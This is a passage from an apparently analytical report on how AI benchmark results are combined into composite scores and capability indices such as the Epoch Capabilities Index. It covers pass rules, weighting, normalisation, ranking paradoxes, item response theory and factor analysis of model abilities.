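| At least nine | 91% | 69% |
| At least eight | 99% | 94% |

Allowing one failure greatly helps the competent system, but it also raises the weak system's chance of passing from 13% to 69%, because an unlucky result and a real gap both count as one failure. Better tests would help more, without loosening the rule. If the competent system had a 99.5% chance of passing each test, it would pass all ten 95% of the time.

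An any-of rule has the opposite problem of producing too many false passes, which matters when a pass is supposed to signal danger. A harmless system with a 5% chance of passing each of ten independent tests would pass at least one about 40% of the time.

These figures assume independent errors. A badly worded instruction that appears in every test could make a system fail several at once, and then the chance of passing all ten would usually be higher than 60%. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives limits for two diagnostic tests that hold whatever the dependence between them. If each test detects 95% of cases and doctors diagnose a disease only when both are positive, they detect at least 90% of cases, which is the sum of the two detection rates minus one. By the same reasoning, a system with a 95% chance of passing each of ten tests has between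 a 50% and a 95% chance of passing them all.

Averaging instead reduces the effect of errors, because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel. Suppose the competent system is equally far above the threshold in every area and the errors follow a normal distribution. It fails the all-of rule 40% of the time, but its average would fall below the same threshold less than once in a million attempts.

The lowest score in a profile also tends to be too low, because it is often one that measurement error has reduced. If Even's true score is 60 in each area and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points, its lowest measured score will average about 55. The bias grows with the number of tests.

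*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a different version of Chojecki's AAI-Index. This version takes an agent's worst result across all the sets of tests for each family of abilities, then requires every family to reach a threshold. In practice, this puts the most thoroughly tested agent at a disadvantage, because an extra set of tests can lower an agent's level but never raise it.

### Evidence from examinations

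Medical schools often require students to pass every component of an assessment, because a good written paper shouldn't excuse poor practical skills. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) studied 147 students at Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and one practical. Each exam had a reliability above 0.75, which testers generally consider good. Seven students failed at least one.

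Möltner and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate what would happen if the same students sat an equivalent set of examinations. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of pass-fail results was only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At the model's failure rate of about 5%, the two sets would agree on roughly 95% of students, mainly because nearly everybody passes. Only about half of those who failed the first time would fail again.

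The all-of rule only partly explains the low kappa. Kappa was also low for each examination separately, and Möltner and colleagues stress that failing students are hard to identify reliably when so few fail. A capability test that almost every new model passes would have the same problem.

Research on examinations gives a reason to prefer averages when the main concern is reliability, meaning that repeating the exam would give the same result. A combined score draws on more questions, whereas the least reliable part can decide the result if candidates must pass every part. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* reports that averaged pass rules tend to be more reliable, but health educators often insist on separate passes. They have a point, because a reliable average can consistently pass a dentist who knows the theory but can't do a filling.

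Retakes considerably weaken a rule that requires a pass in every part. Heidelberg's students could repeat each examination twice, so they needed to pass only one of three attempts at each. Möltner and colleagues estimated that, if students learned nothing between attempts, only about half of those below the required standard would ultimately fail.

An AI developer can repeat a test much more easily than a student can. A model with a 20% chance of passing by luck has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and averaging their scores instead of keeping the best one. Averaging also reduces measurement error.

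## How scaling and weighting change the ranking

Averaging results from different tests requires choosing how to express them, and that choice alone can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 90% on one test and 20% on a harder one, while model B scores 80% and 28%. Model A has the higher average, 55% to 54%.

Suppose the scores on a leaderboard run from 50 to 90 on the first test and from 10 to 30 on the second. Under min-max normalisation, which sets the weakest result to 0 and the strongest to 1, model A gets 1 and 0.5, and model B gets 0.75 and 0.9, so B has the higher average. B also ranks higher by geometric mean if the builder counts correct answers, but A ranks higher if the builder counts errors.

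| Method | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of raw scores | 55 | 54 | A |
| Mean after min-max normalisation | 0.75 | 0.825 | B |
| Geometric mean of accuracies | 42.4 | 47.3 | B |
| Geometric mean of error rates (lower is better) | 28.3 | 37.9 | A |

The geometric mean responds to ratios, and the ratios change depending on whether you count right answers or errors. B gets 40% more answers right than A on the hard test, while A gets only 12.5% more right than B on the easy one. But A makes half as many errors as B on the easy test, while B makes only 10% fewer than A on the hard one. Someone who relies on routine answers might care most about halving the errors, while someone with hard research problems might care most about solving 40% more of them.

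Min-max normalisation changes the order because it changes the weights. The first test has a range of 40 points and the second a range of 20, so dividing by the range makes a raw point on the second test worth twice as much. This is equivalent to weighting the raw scores by one third and two thirds. Model A leads on raw scores only if the first test has more than 44% of the weight.

The ranges also depend on which other models are on the leaderboard. If the builder removes the model that scored 50 on the first test and the next-lowest score there is 70, B's normalised score on that test falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Its average drops to 0.70, which puts A ahead again with 0.75, although neither model has changed. A builder can prevent this by fixing the end points of each range in advance, for instance at the score expected from random guessing and a perfect score. The fixed end points still act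 as weights, but they don't change when models are added or removed.

### Which averages survive a change of units

Economists who build environmental indices have the same problem when they combine variables such as air pollution and noise. In *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, Welsch calls an index meaningful if it ranks situations the same way whatever units the builder uses for the variables. Many indices fail this test. Ebert and Welsch warned in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität* (2003) that many environmental indicators in use can lead to contradictory verdicts. Their *Meaningful environmental indices* (2004) approached the problem through social choice theory, the study of how to combine many rankings or preferences into one.

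Whether an average keeps the same ranking when scores are rescaled depends on the kind of scale and on whether all the tests share a unit. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero but an arbitrary unit. An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit.

| Scale | Example | What gives the same ranking in any units |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, separate units | seconds on one test, dollars on another | geometric mean |
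| Ratio, shared unit | hours on every test | any power mean |
| Interval, shared unit and zero | temperatures in several cities | arithmetic mean, minimum |
| Interval, separate units and zeros | unrelated rating scales | no average, only a ranking by one test alone |

The first row holds because switching one test from seconds to minutes shrinks every model's result on that test by the same factor. The models' geometric means then all shrink by a common factor, so their order stays the same. The order of the arithmetic means can change, because the switch makes that test count for less.

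Reviewers often divide a computer's benchmark results by those of a reference machine. *How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) recommended summarising these ratios with the geometric mean, because the arithmetic mean can change the ranking when the reference machine changes. Suppose computer X runs two programs in 10 and 40 seconds, and computer Y takes 20 seconds for each. Relative to X, Y's times are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. Relative to Y, X's times are 0.5 and 2, so X looks 25% slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. The same applies to AI scores expressed as a percentage of a human baseline on each test.

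A ranking that doesn't depend on the reference machine can still be wrong. X and Y have the same geometric mean, but a person who runs both programs once waits 50 seconds with X and 40 with Y.

Accuracy fits awkwardly into this scheme because it has two natural zeros, no correct answers and no errors. Switching from accuracy to error rate moves the zero, which can change the ranking by geometric mean. Correcting for random guessing also moves the zero. The arithmetic mean gives the same ranking for accuracy and error rate, because the average error rate is always 100 minus the average accuracy. Models A and B have average error rates of 45 and 46, so A stays ahead.

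The raw average of 55% is also the chance of a correct answer if someone picks one of the two tests at random and then a random question from it. It is therefore a sound description of the results, though not necessarily a measure of ability.

### Weights and actual influence

*Step 5*, a set of European Commission training slides by Kovacic, lists relative importance and trade-off as two common interpretations of weights. In an additive score, a weight is strictly a trade-off between points on different tests. How much a test influences the ranking also depends on how much the models differ on it. Long-term memory storage has a weight of 10% in the AGI score, but it contributed nothing to the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 because both scored zero.

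Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, propose a measure of this influence. For a composite y and a component xᵢ, it is

Sᵢ = variance of E(y | xᵢ) / variance of y

Here E(y | xᵢ) is the average composite score among systems with a given score on component i. The measure is the share of the variation in the composite that would disappear, on average, if every system had the same score on that component. When the component and the composite are linearly related, the measure equals their squared correlation.

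Their example is a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with equal weights. If the three measures are unrelated and publications have a variance of 7 while the others have a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variation in the ratings and the others for 11% each. (The 2011 version of the paper prints 1.6% for each of the others, but the shares of unrelated measures have to add up to 100%.)

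The dean could standardise the measures by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all three have the same variance. That wouldn't remove the effect of correlation. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are uncorrelated with either, S is 66% for teaching and for administration but only 23% for publications. Someone who does well at teaching tends to do well at administration too, so the two measures reinforce each other. Standardising also makes editions of an index hard to compare if the mean and variance change between them.

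Paruolo and colleagues found large mismatches between weights and influence in published indices. In the *Times Higher Education Supplement*'s 2008 university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only 9% of the total influence. The four indicators in the 2009 Human Development Index had weights from 11% to 33% but roughly equal influence. The indicators were so strongly correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of indicators had the same weight, but holding one constant would have removed about two thirds of the variation in the index, while holding the other constant would have removed less than a tenth.

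Their measure overstates some of these mismatches because it rises with the square of the weight. Even if two tests are unrelated and vary equally, weights of 2 to 1 produce an influence of 4 to 1. An older measure, the effective weight, divides the covariance between a weighted component and the composite by the variance of the composite. In the dean's second case, it gives 39% each for teaching and administration and 23% for publications, so teaching counts 1.7 times as much as publications instead of nearly three times. Paruolo and colleagues reject effective weights because they can be negative, which makes them hard to read as shares. By both measures, equal weights didn't produce equal influence.

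Changing the weights often can't give each component its declared influence. Paruolo and colleagues tried to calculate weights that would do this for five additive indices. In four of them, at least one component would have needed a negative weight, so doing better on it would have lowered the total.

In *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (2017), Becker, Saisana and colleagues show how to separate a component's own influence on the composite from the influence it has through correlation with other components. They predict each component from all the others, then calculate how much of the composite's variation is explained by the part the others can't predict. If that part explains almost nothing, the component's influence comes from its correlation with other components, and changing its weight will barely affect the results. They consider it a conceptual problem if correlation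 reduces a component's influence, because doing well on that component then tends to go with doing badly on others. For the Sustainable Society Index, the conclusion was to show the indicators separately.

Equal influence may not be the right goal for a builder of AI scores. If all leading models score between 96% and 98% on a test, giving that test as much influence as the others would require a huge weight, which would mostly amplify measurement error. A builder who chose the weights to express trade-offs between areas has no reason to change them just because the models are similar in one area. The mismatch between weight and influence matters when the builder tells readers that the ranking depends equally on every area.

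### Tests that overlap

Including two tests of nearly the same skill gives that skill twice the weight. Our two hypothetical models, Even and Uneven, both average 60 on four tests. If a fifth test duplicates the first area, Even scores another 60 and Uneven another 100, which raises Uneven's average to 68 and leaves Even's at 60. If the fifth test duplicates Uneven's worst area instead, Uneven's average falls to 48.

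The same happens in indices with many indicators. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe’s Sustainable Development Goal performance* gives equal weight to 166 indicators. Since 57 of them concern the environment, the environment gets 34% of the weight.

AI benchmarks overlap a lot. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which examines a large collection of tests for AI agents, found that a single weighted combination of benchmark scores captured 67.1% of the variance across benchmarks, but only 32.0% across individual tasks. Benchmark averages therefore hide many differences between systems on individual tasks. The overlap also varies between benchmarks. A few tasks, chosen after the results were known, reproduced the full ranking almost perfectly on WideSearch (a rank correlation of 0.99), but less well on CyberGym (0.75).

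A builder can deal with duplicate tests by averaging their scores first and giving the result a single weight. But correlation alone doesn't prove that two tests are duplicates. Health and income are strongly correlated across countries, yet few people would drop health from an index of human development. Mathematics and coding scores may likewise rise together because developers improve both skills at once, but a user may still need both.

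### Counting wins instead of points

Some leaderboards avoid the problem of scale by ignoring the size of each lead. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, call these ordinal benchmarks, as opposed to cardinal ones, which average the scores. A common ordinal method is the mean win rate, which HELM, a collection of language model tests, uses. With m models and n tests, it is

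win rate of model i = number of times i beats another model on a test / (n(m − 1))

Zhang and Hardt divide by m instead of m − 1, which doesn't affect the order. Replacing scores with their logarithms or adjusting for guessing doesn't affect it either, because neither changes which model wins a test. Models A and B from the start of this section would tie, with one win each.

A drawback of ranking models by win rate is that the order of two models can depend on a third. Suppose models P and Q take five tests. P wins three and Q wins two, so P leads by 60% to 40%. Adding model R can reverse that order, depending on how often R beats each of them.

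| Tests | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | P, Q | P, Q, R |
| 4 and 5 | Q, P | Q, R, P |

P now has six wins out of ten, with three against Q and three against R. Q has seven, with two against P and five against R. Q leads by 70% to 60%, although their scores have not changed and P still beats Q on three of the five tests.

The win rate doesn't measure the margin between two models, so the number of models that finish between them in effect takes its place. R finishes between Q and P on the last two tests, which makes Q's wins over P there count for more. If R is a smaller version of Q, Q's developer can manipulate the ranking by submitting R to put Q in first place.

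### Arrow's theorem

A better formula for combining ranks can't remove the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. They show that no method of combining ranks can meet all four of these conditions:

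- No single test dictates the final order.
- If every test ranks one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- The final order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.
- The method produces a ranking for every possible pattern of results, with at least three tests and three models.

The mean win rate violates the third condition. One could try to satisfy it by comparing models two at a time and ranking whichever wins more tests higher, but this doesn't always produce a ranking. In Zhang and Hardt's example with three models and nine tests, the first model beats the second on six tests, the second beats the third on seven, and the third beats the first on five.

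The theorem doesn't rule out averaging scores, because an average uses the margins between scores, which ranks leave out. But averaging assumes that a point on one test is comparable to a point on another. If every test has its own arbitrary unit and zero, that assumption fails and the only option left is to rank by a single test, which violates the first condition. Anyone building a combined score therefore has to defend either a common scale or a ranking that can change when new models are added.

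### Diverse benchmarks are less stable

Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable real benchmarks are. They define a benchmark's diversity as how much the ranking of models varies across its tasks, from 0 if every task gives the same ranking to 1 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. They define its sensitivity as the most they can alter the ranking by making a change that shouldn't matter.

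For seven cardinal benchmarks, that change replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. On average, this shrinks the gaps between models on the task without changing their order, so it affects the final ranking in the same way as lowering the task's weight. An algorithm then searched for the combination of changes that reordered the models most.

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and sensitivity. The search reversed the order of 54% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, and 12% on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks with a diversity of 0.13.

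This relationship is partly arithmetic. Changing positive weights can reverse the order of two models only if each beats the other on at least one task. A benchmark that covers many different abilities therefore gives the weights more influence over the ranking. Its builder could make the ranking more stable by removing some of that variety, but this would make the benchmark less useful.

The 54% is also a worst case, because the search could leave 1% or less of a task's answers intact, which is like weighting one task at least a hundred times as much as another. Few builders would defend such weights. In a fairer test, the search had to keep at least half of the answers in every task, so the weights differed by at most a factor of two. It still reversed 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and one of the 100 models moved about 45 places.

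For eleven ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models by win rate and then added whichever weaker models changed that order most. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one leading model moved by half the length of the ranking or more. Seven of the eleven benchmarks compared only 26 image generators, so the ranking had about five models and a move of half its length could be as small as two places.

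### Recomputing the ranking under other choices

A builder can test how much a ranking depends on such choices by recalculating it many times with different ones. Drawing on work by Saisana and colleagues, *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* lists seven sources of uncertainty in a composite: the choice of indicators, the choice of data, data editing, normalisation, the weighting scheme, the values of the weights and the formula. The OECD handbook divides this testing into uncertainty analysis, which shows how much the results vary, and sensitivity analysis, which traces the variation to particular choices.

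For example, suppose that in comparing models A and B, the builder considers all weights from 25% to 75% for the first test equally defensible and uses each of the four methods from the first table equally often.

| Method | Weight of the first test above which A leads | Share of runs in which A leads |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of raw scores | 44% | 61% |
| Mean after min-max normalisation | 62% | 27% |
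| Geometric mean of accuracies | 74% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of error rates | 13% | 100% |

Model A leads in 47% of all runs, so these results don't separate the two models. The measure of influence from Paruolo and colleagues also works here, with the winner as the output and the builder's choices as the inputs. The method alone accounts for about 55% of the variation in which model wins, and the weight alone for about 18%. The rest depends on the combination of the two. The method matters most, so a builder who wants to settle the order should justify it first.

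Other comparisons are much more robust. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten areas of the AGI score and higher in seven, so it has the higher arithmetic mean under any set of positive weights. A geometric mean without a floor constant would tie the two models at zero, because both score zero on memory storage. GPT-5's percentage is far less certain than its lead over GPT-4, since defensible changes to the weights put it between 44% and 61%. GPT-5 would therefore pass a 50% threshold with some of those weights and fail it with others. An analysis of a threshold should report how often changing the weights changes whether a model passes, as well as how often it changes the ranking.

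The analysis should also include changes to the tests. The September 2026 revisions of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index were an unplanned experiment of this kind. Of the six possible pairs among four leading models, three kept the same clear winner, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra swapped places, and a tie appeared or disappeared in the other two. For benchmarks with many tasks, *Social Foundations of Computation's BenchBench* (2024), a free software package, automates tests of diversity and sensitivity like those of Zhang and Hardt.

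The result of a sensitivity analysis depends on which alternatives the builder tests. A builder can make any ranking look fragile by including absurd weights, or make it look solid by varying only the weights and keeping a questionable formula. Model A's 47% would rise to 61% if the builder allowed only raw averages. Publishing the list of alternatives before calculating the results makes both harder to do. The list should leave out methods that don't suit the purpose. An arithmetic mean, for example, doesn't suit a job that requires every ability, and including it would only add noise.

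## Indices that infer one underlying ability

An index that uses item response theory estimates its weights from the benchmark results, whereas every composite described so far needs someone to choose them. It treats each score as evidence about two unknowns, the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty.

According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini (a smaller version of GPT-5) at its medium reasoning setting scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath. The average of these scores is 48.5%, but adding or removing a test would change it. Item response theory explains the gap between them by FrontierMath being much harder. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses this method, gives the model a score of 142.

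### Fitting abilities and difficulties together

Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded that paper, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the ECI as an independent product. The current formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

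where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. This is the same S-shaped curve that makes scores saturate, with the slope in the role of discrimination. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and only about 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21).

The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown at first, so Epoch AI estimates them together from the scores. A model's estimated capability depends on how hard its benchmarks are, which is itself estimated from how well strong models do on them. The scores narrow down these values if enough models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks. The estimation produces a range of plausible capability values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the mean as the model's ECI, along with a 90% interval.

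The scores can't settle where the scale starts or how long its unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For a model with a raw estimate c,

ECI = 130 + 20 × (c − c of Sonnet) / (c of GPT-5 − c of Sonnet)

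The two anchors have no margin of error by construction. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

Few models have scores on all 41 of the index's benchmarks. The estimation uses only the scores that exist, so a missing result doesn't count as a zero. Epoch AI includes a model if at least four of its scores, after normalisation, lie between 10% and 90%, where a score is most informative about ability. Ignoring missing scores works well if the gaps are unrelated to how a model would have scored, but developers may leave out benchmarks on which their models did badly. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in its *FAQ*. To reduce it, Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

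Testers can also run the same model in several settings, for example with more or less reasoning. Aigazine's *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method* reports that Epoch AI now uses each model's best result across all settings. This suits an index of what models can do, but the best of several noisy results tends to be too high. If four settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the best score would average about 3 points above the true value. Models tested in more settings therefore get a small advantage.

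### Adding a harder test

Old scores stay comparable when a new benchmark is added. For example, models K, L and M have taken an old test with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1. Their scores of 50%, 88% and 97% give ability estimates of 130, 150 and 165.

L and M then take a new, harder test and score 12% and 38%. Turning the formula around gives log(s / (1 − s)) = α(C − D) for a score s, so

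- for L, −2.0 = α(150 − D)
- for M, −0.5 = α(165 − D)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 1.5 = 15α, so the new test has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 170. A newer model, N, takes only the new test and scores 73%. Since log(0.73/0.27) is 1.0, N's ability is 180, ten points above the test's difficulty.

| Model | Old test | New test | Average of available scores | Estimated capability |
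|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 50% | – | 50% | 130 |
| L | 88% | 12% | 50% | 150 |
| M | 97% | 38% | 67.5% | 165 |
| N | – | 73% | 73% | 180 |

L's average would fall from 88% to 50%, level with K's, because L took a hard test that K never tried. The capability estimates don't change. N is also 50 points ahead of K, although they have no test in common. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents this kind of comparison as one of the index's advantages.

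Real scores are noisier, and Epoch AI refits everything whenever it adds data, so older values shift slightly. The link between tests is also only as reliable as the scores of the models that took both. If M had scored 45% on the new test and stayed at 165, the new test's difficulty would have been 167 and its slope 0.12, and N would have fallen from 180 to 175. M's own position is uncertain too, since a score of 98% on the old test would have put it at 169.

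Anthropic has an internal version of the ECI that covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's because too few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a third-party page about the organisation.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The table gives values for several leading models, taken from different editions of the index. A model's value can differ by a few tenths of a point between editions.

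| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

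The highest ECI grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI also reports that since OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. At the faster rate, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 equals about two months of progress, and their intervals overlap.

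The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no maximum, so it can compare models from GPT-4 to Astra even though many of the tests used on GPT-4 no longer separate leading models. It still requires a supply of hard tests, because a model that scored above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks would fail Epoch AI's rule for inclusion and have no ECI.

The units and zero point are arbitrary, so Astra's score of 167 doesn't mean that it is 11% more capable than GPT-5. Epoch AI does consider differences comparable, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. However, that equality depends on the assumed curve. Stretching the upper part of the scale and adjusting the curves to match would give exactly the same predicted scores.

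People already use these distances. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that the median academic paper evaluating language models tested models 10.45 ECI points below the best available at the time. It describes this as 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). Such a ratio is valid only if the index spaces models correctly as well as ranking them correctly. On Zhu's similar scale, removing six suspect benchmarks changed the spacing considerably but barely affected the order.

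An alternative is to tie the scale to a familiar unit, such as time. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the ECI gives up this interpretability to combine many benchmarks. But equal steps on the time scale aren't equally difficult either. From METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

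Comparisons with other measures give the ECI some support. Across 504 models, it has a rank correlation of 0.930 with Zhu's scale, which uses much of the same data. Zhu's scale also correlates at 0.70 with people's preferences between chatbots, but Zhu warns that almost any competent measure would pass these checks. In a stricter check, Zhu estimated abilities from individual questions within five benchmarks and compared them with the overall scale. The median correlation was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10.

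### What the single ability leaves out

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reflects only abilities that benchmarks test, and it averages a model's strengths and weaknesses across those benchmarks. A highly specialised model may therefore have a low ECI and still be excellent in its field. For this reason, Epoch AI also publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 in mathematics and an ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with an ECI of 160, but less well on other tests.

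Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which inflates the result. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. The index may therefore understate how far those models trail proprietary ones.

A less obvious drawback of letting the data set the weights is that it discounts tests that could reveal a separate ability. A benchmark gets a steep slope when its scores rise quickly with the ability that the other benchmarks also measure. If two benchmarks are equally noisy and a model scores the same on both, each one's influence on the estimate is proportional to the square of its slope. By that rule, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model whose ability matches their shared difficulty. A test of memory from one session to the next, on which strong models might do no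 better than weak ones, would probably get a shallow slope and very little weight.

Strong areas can also compensate for weak ones more than in an ordinary average. Suppose Even and Uneven take four tests with the same difficulty and slope. Zhu's version of the method slightly adjusts scores of 0 and 100%, then in effect averages log(s / (1 − s)) over the tests, where s is the score on each test. Even gets 0.4. Uneven gets 1.6, as would a model that scored 84% on all four tests. Uneven's zero cancels one of its two perfect scores, and the other perfect score far outweighs its 40%. The ECI would exclude Uneven because only one of its scores lies between 10% and 90%.

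*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results and gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. If AI does better than people on other benchmarks, no single scale can rank both groups correctly on all of them. Extra abilities can fix that, but each test-taker then gets a profile of several scores rather than a single number.

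### The same method on research code

In *FrontierCS 2* (October 2026), Mang, Zheng and colleagues adapted the ECI for AI agents that do computer science research. They took code released with published papers, deleted each paper's main contribution and asked the agents to write a replacement. An agent passes a task if its version beats the original on every metric, such as speed and accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the 48 tasks, more than any other agent, and 16 of the tasks were not passed by any agent.

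An attempt passes a FrontierCS task only if it beats every metric, so the pass rate ignores how close a failed attempt came. The FrontierCS index instead uses which metrics each attempt beat and how far its score was from the original's. If every attempt either beats both of two metrics or misses both, Mang and colleagues count them as one, so duplicates don't make a task look harder. They set a reference model, Kimi K2.7, at zero, and a ten-point lead multiplies an agent's odds of beating a metric by about 2.7. The strongest agent would pass a task of median difficulty about half the time.

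An agent's overall strength only partly predicts its performance on a given task, which departs from that strength with a standard deviation of about 20 points. So an agent ten points behind another would still come out stronger on about 36% of tasks. Each agent tried each task once, so the data can't separate luck from aptitude for particular tasks. The ranking also depends on the budget for each attempt, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ahead when it is very small and Claude Opus 5.5 ahead when it is large.

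### How much one dimension explains

The ECI assumes a single ability. Principal component analysis can check how much of the difference between models one dimension can describe. On a graph with one axis for each benchmark and one point for each model, the points form a cloud, and the first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along it is a weighted sum of its scores. The second component is the longest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. A European formula for scoring AI models also uses principal component analysis.

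If n benchmarks vary equally and every pair has a correlation of r, the first component's share of the variance is

share = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With ten benchmarks, the share is 82% when r is 0.8, 55% when r is 0.5 and 10% when the benchmarks are unrelated. Factor analysis is a similar method that models the correlations as the result of a few unobserved factors and treats the remaining variation as specific to each test.

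Studies of earlier language models disagreed about how many factors explain their scores. Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023) and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. David Ilić's *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023) found one factor that accounted for 85% of the variance. In 2024, Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests and reported a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one component explained about 80% of the variance in standard benchmark scores and three explained about 97%.

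Later work also found more than one dimension. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI identified general capability and a second component, which he called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it, with strong results on agent tasks and weaker ones in vision and mathematics. In the Harbor-Index analysis, one combination of scores explained about half as much of the variance across individual tasks as across benchmarks, so analyzing benchmark averages can make models' strengths look more alike than they are. Zhu leaves open whether there is one dimension or several, because too few models have taken the same tests.

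### From correlation to a general ability

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and inferred that a general intelligence was the cause. The same argument for AI is that a common ability best explains why scores rise together, and that a model with more of it should also do better on untested tasks. The correlations are stronger evidence for this prediction than for the existence of a common ability.

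Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, showed in 1916 that correlated scores don't require a general ability. Suppose a mind has a large pool of unrelated small skills and every test draws on a random 80% of them. Any two tests then share many skills, and their scores correlate at 0.8. The first principal component of ten such tests would explain 82% of the variance, although no general ability exists.

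Common training is another possible cause. More data and computing power improve many skills at once, and developers work on many benchmarks at the same time. The first component might then mostly measure how much a developer invested in a model. Many of the models on public leaderboards are also modified versions of the same few originals, so hundreds of them may provide far less evidence than hundreds of independent models would. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or acquired expertise. If researchers trained a model only on mathematics and its unrelated skills also improved, that would be better evidence of a shared ability than further correlations.

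The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part and a part specific to the test, and the specific part has a variance of 1. In a sample that runs from tiny models to the best available, the general part might have a variance of 4. Any two tests would then have a correlation of 0.8, and the first component would explain 82% of the variance across ten tests. Among the leading models alone, the general part might have a variance of 0.25, which would lower the correlation to 0.2 and the first component's share to 28%, even though the tests and the structure of abilities are the same.

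The ADeLe Team, which developed the rated test questions that Burden and colleagues used, makes a related objection. Factor analysis works on differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that nearly all models have or nearly all lack. For example, it would miss long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero. The structure of abilities is also stable over time in people, whereas developers keep changing the population of AI models.

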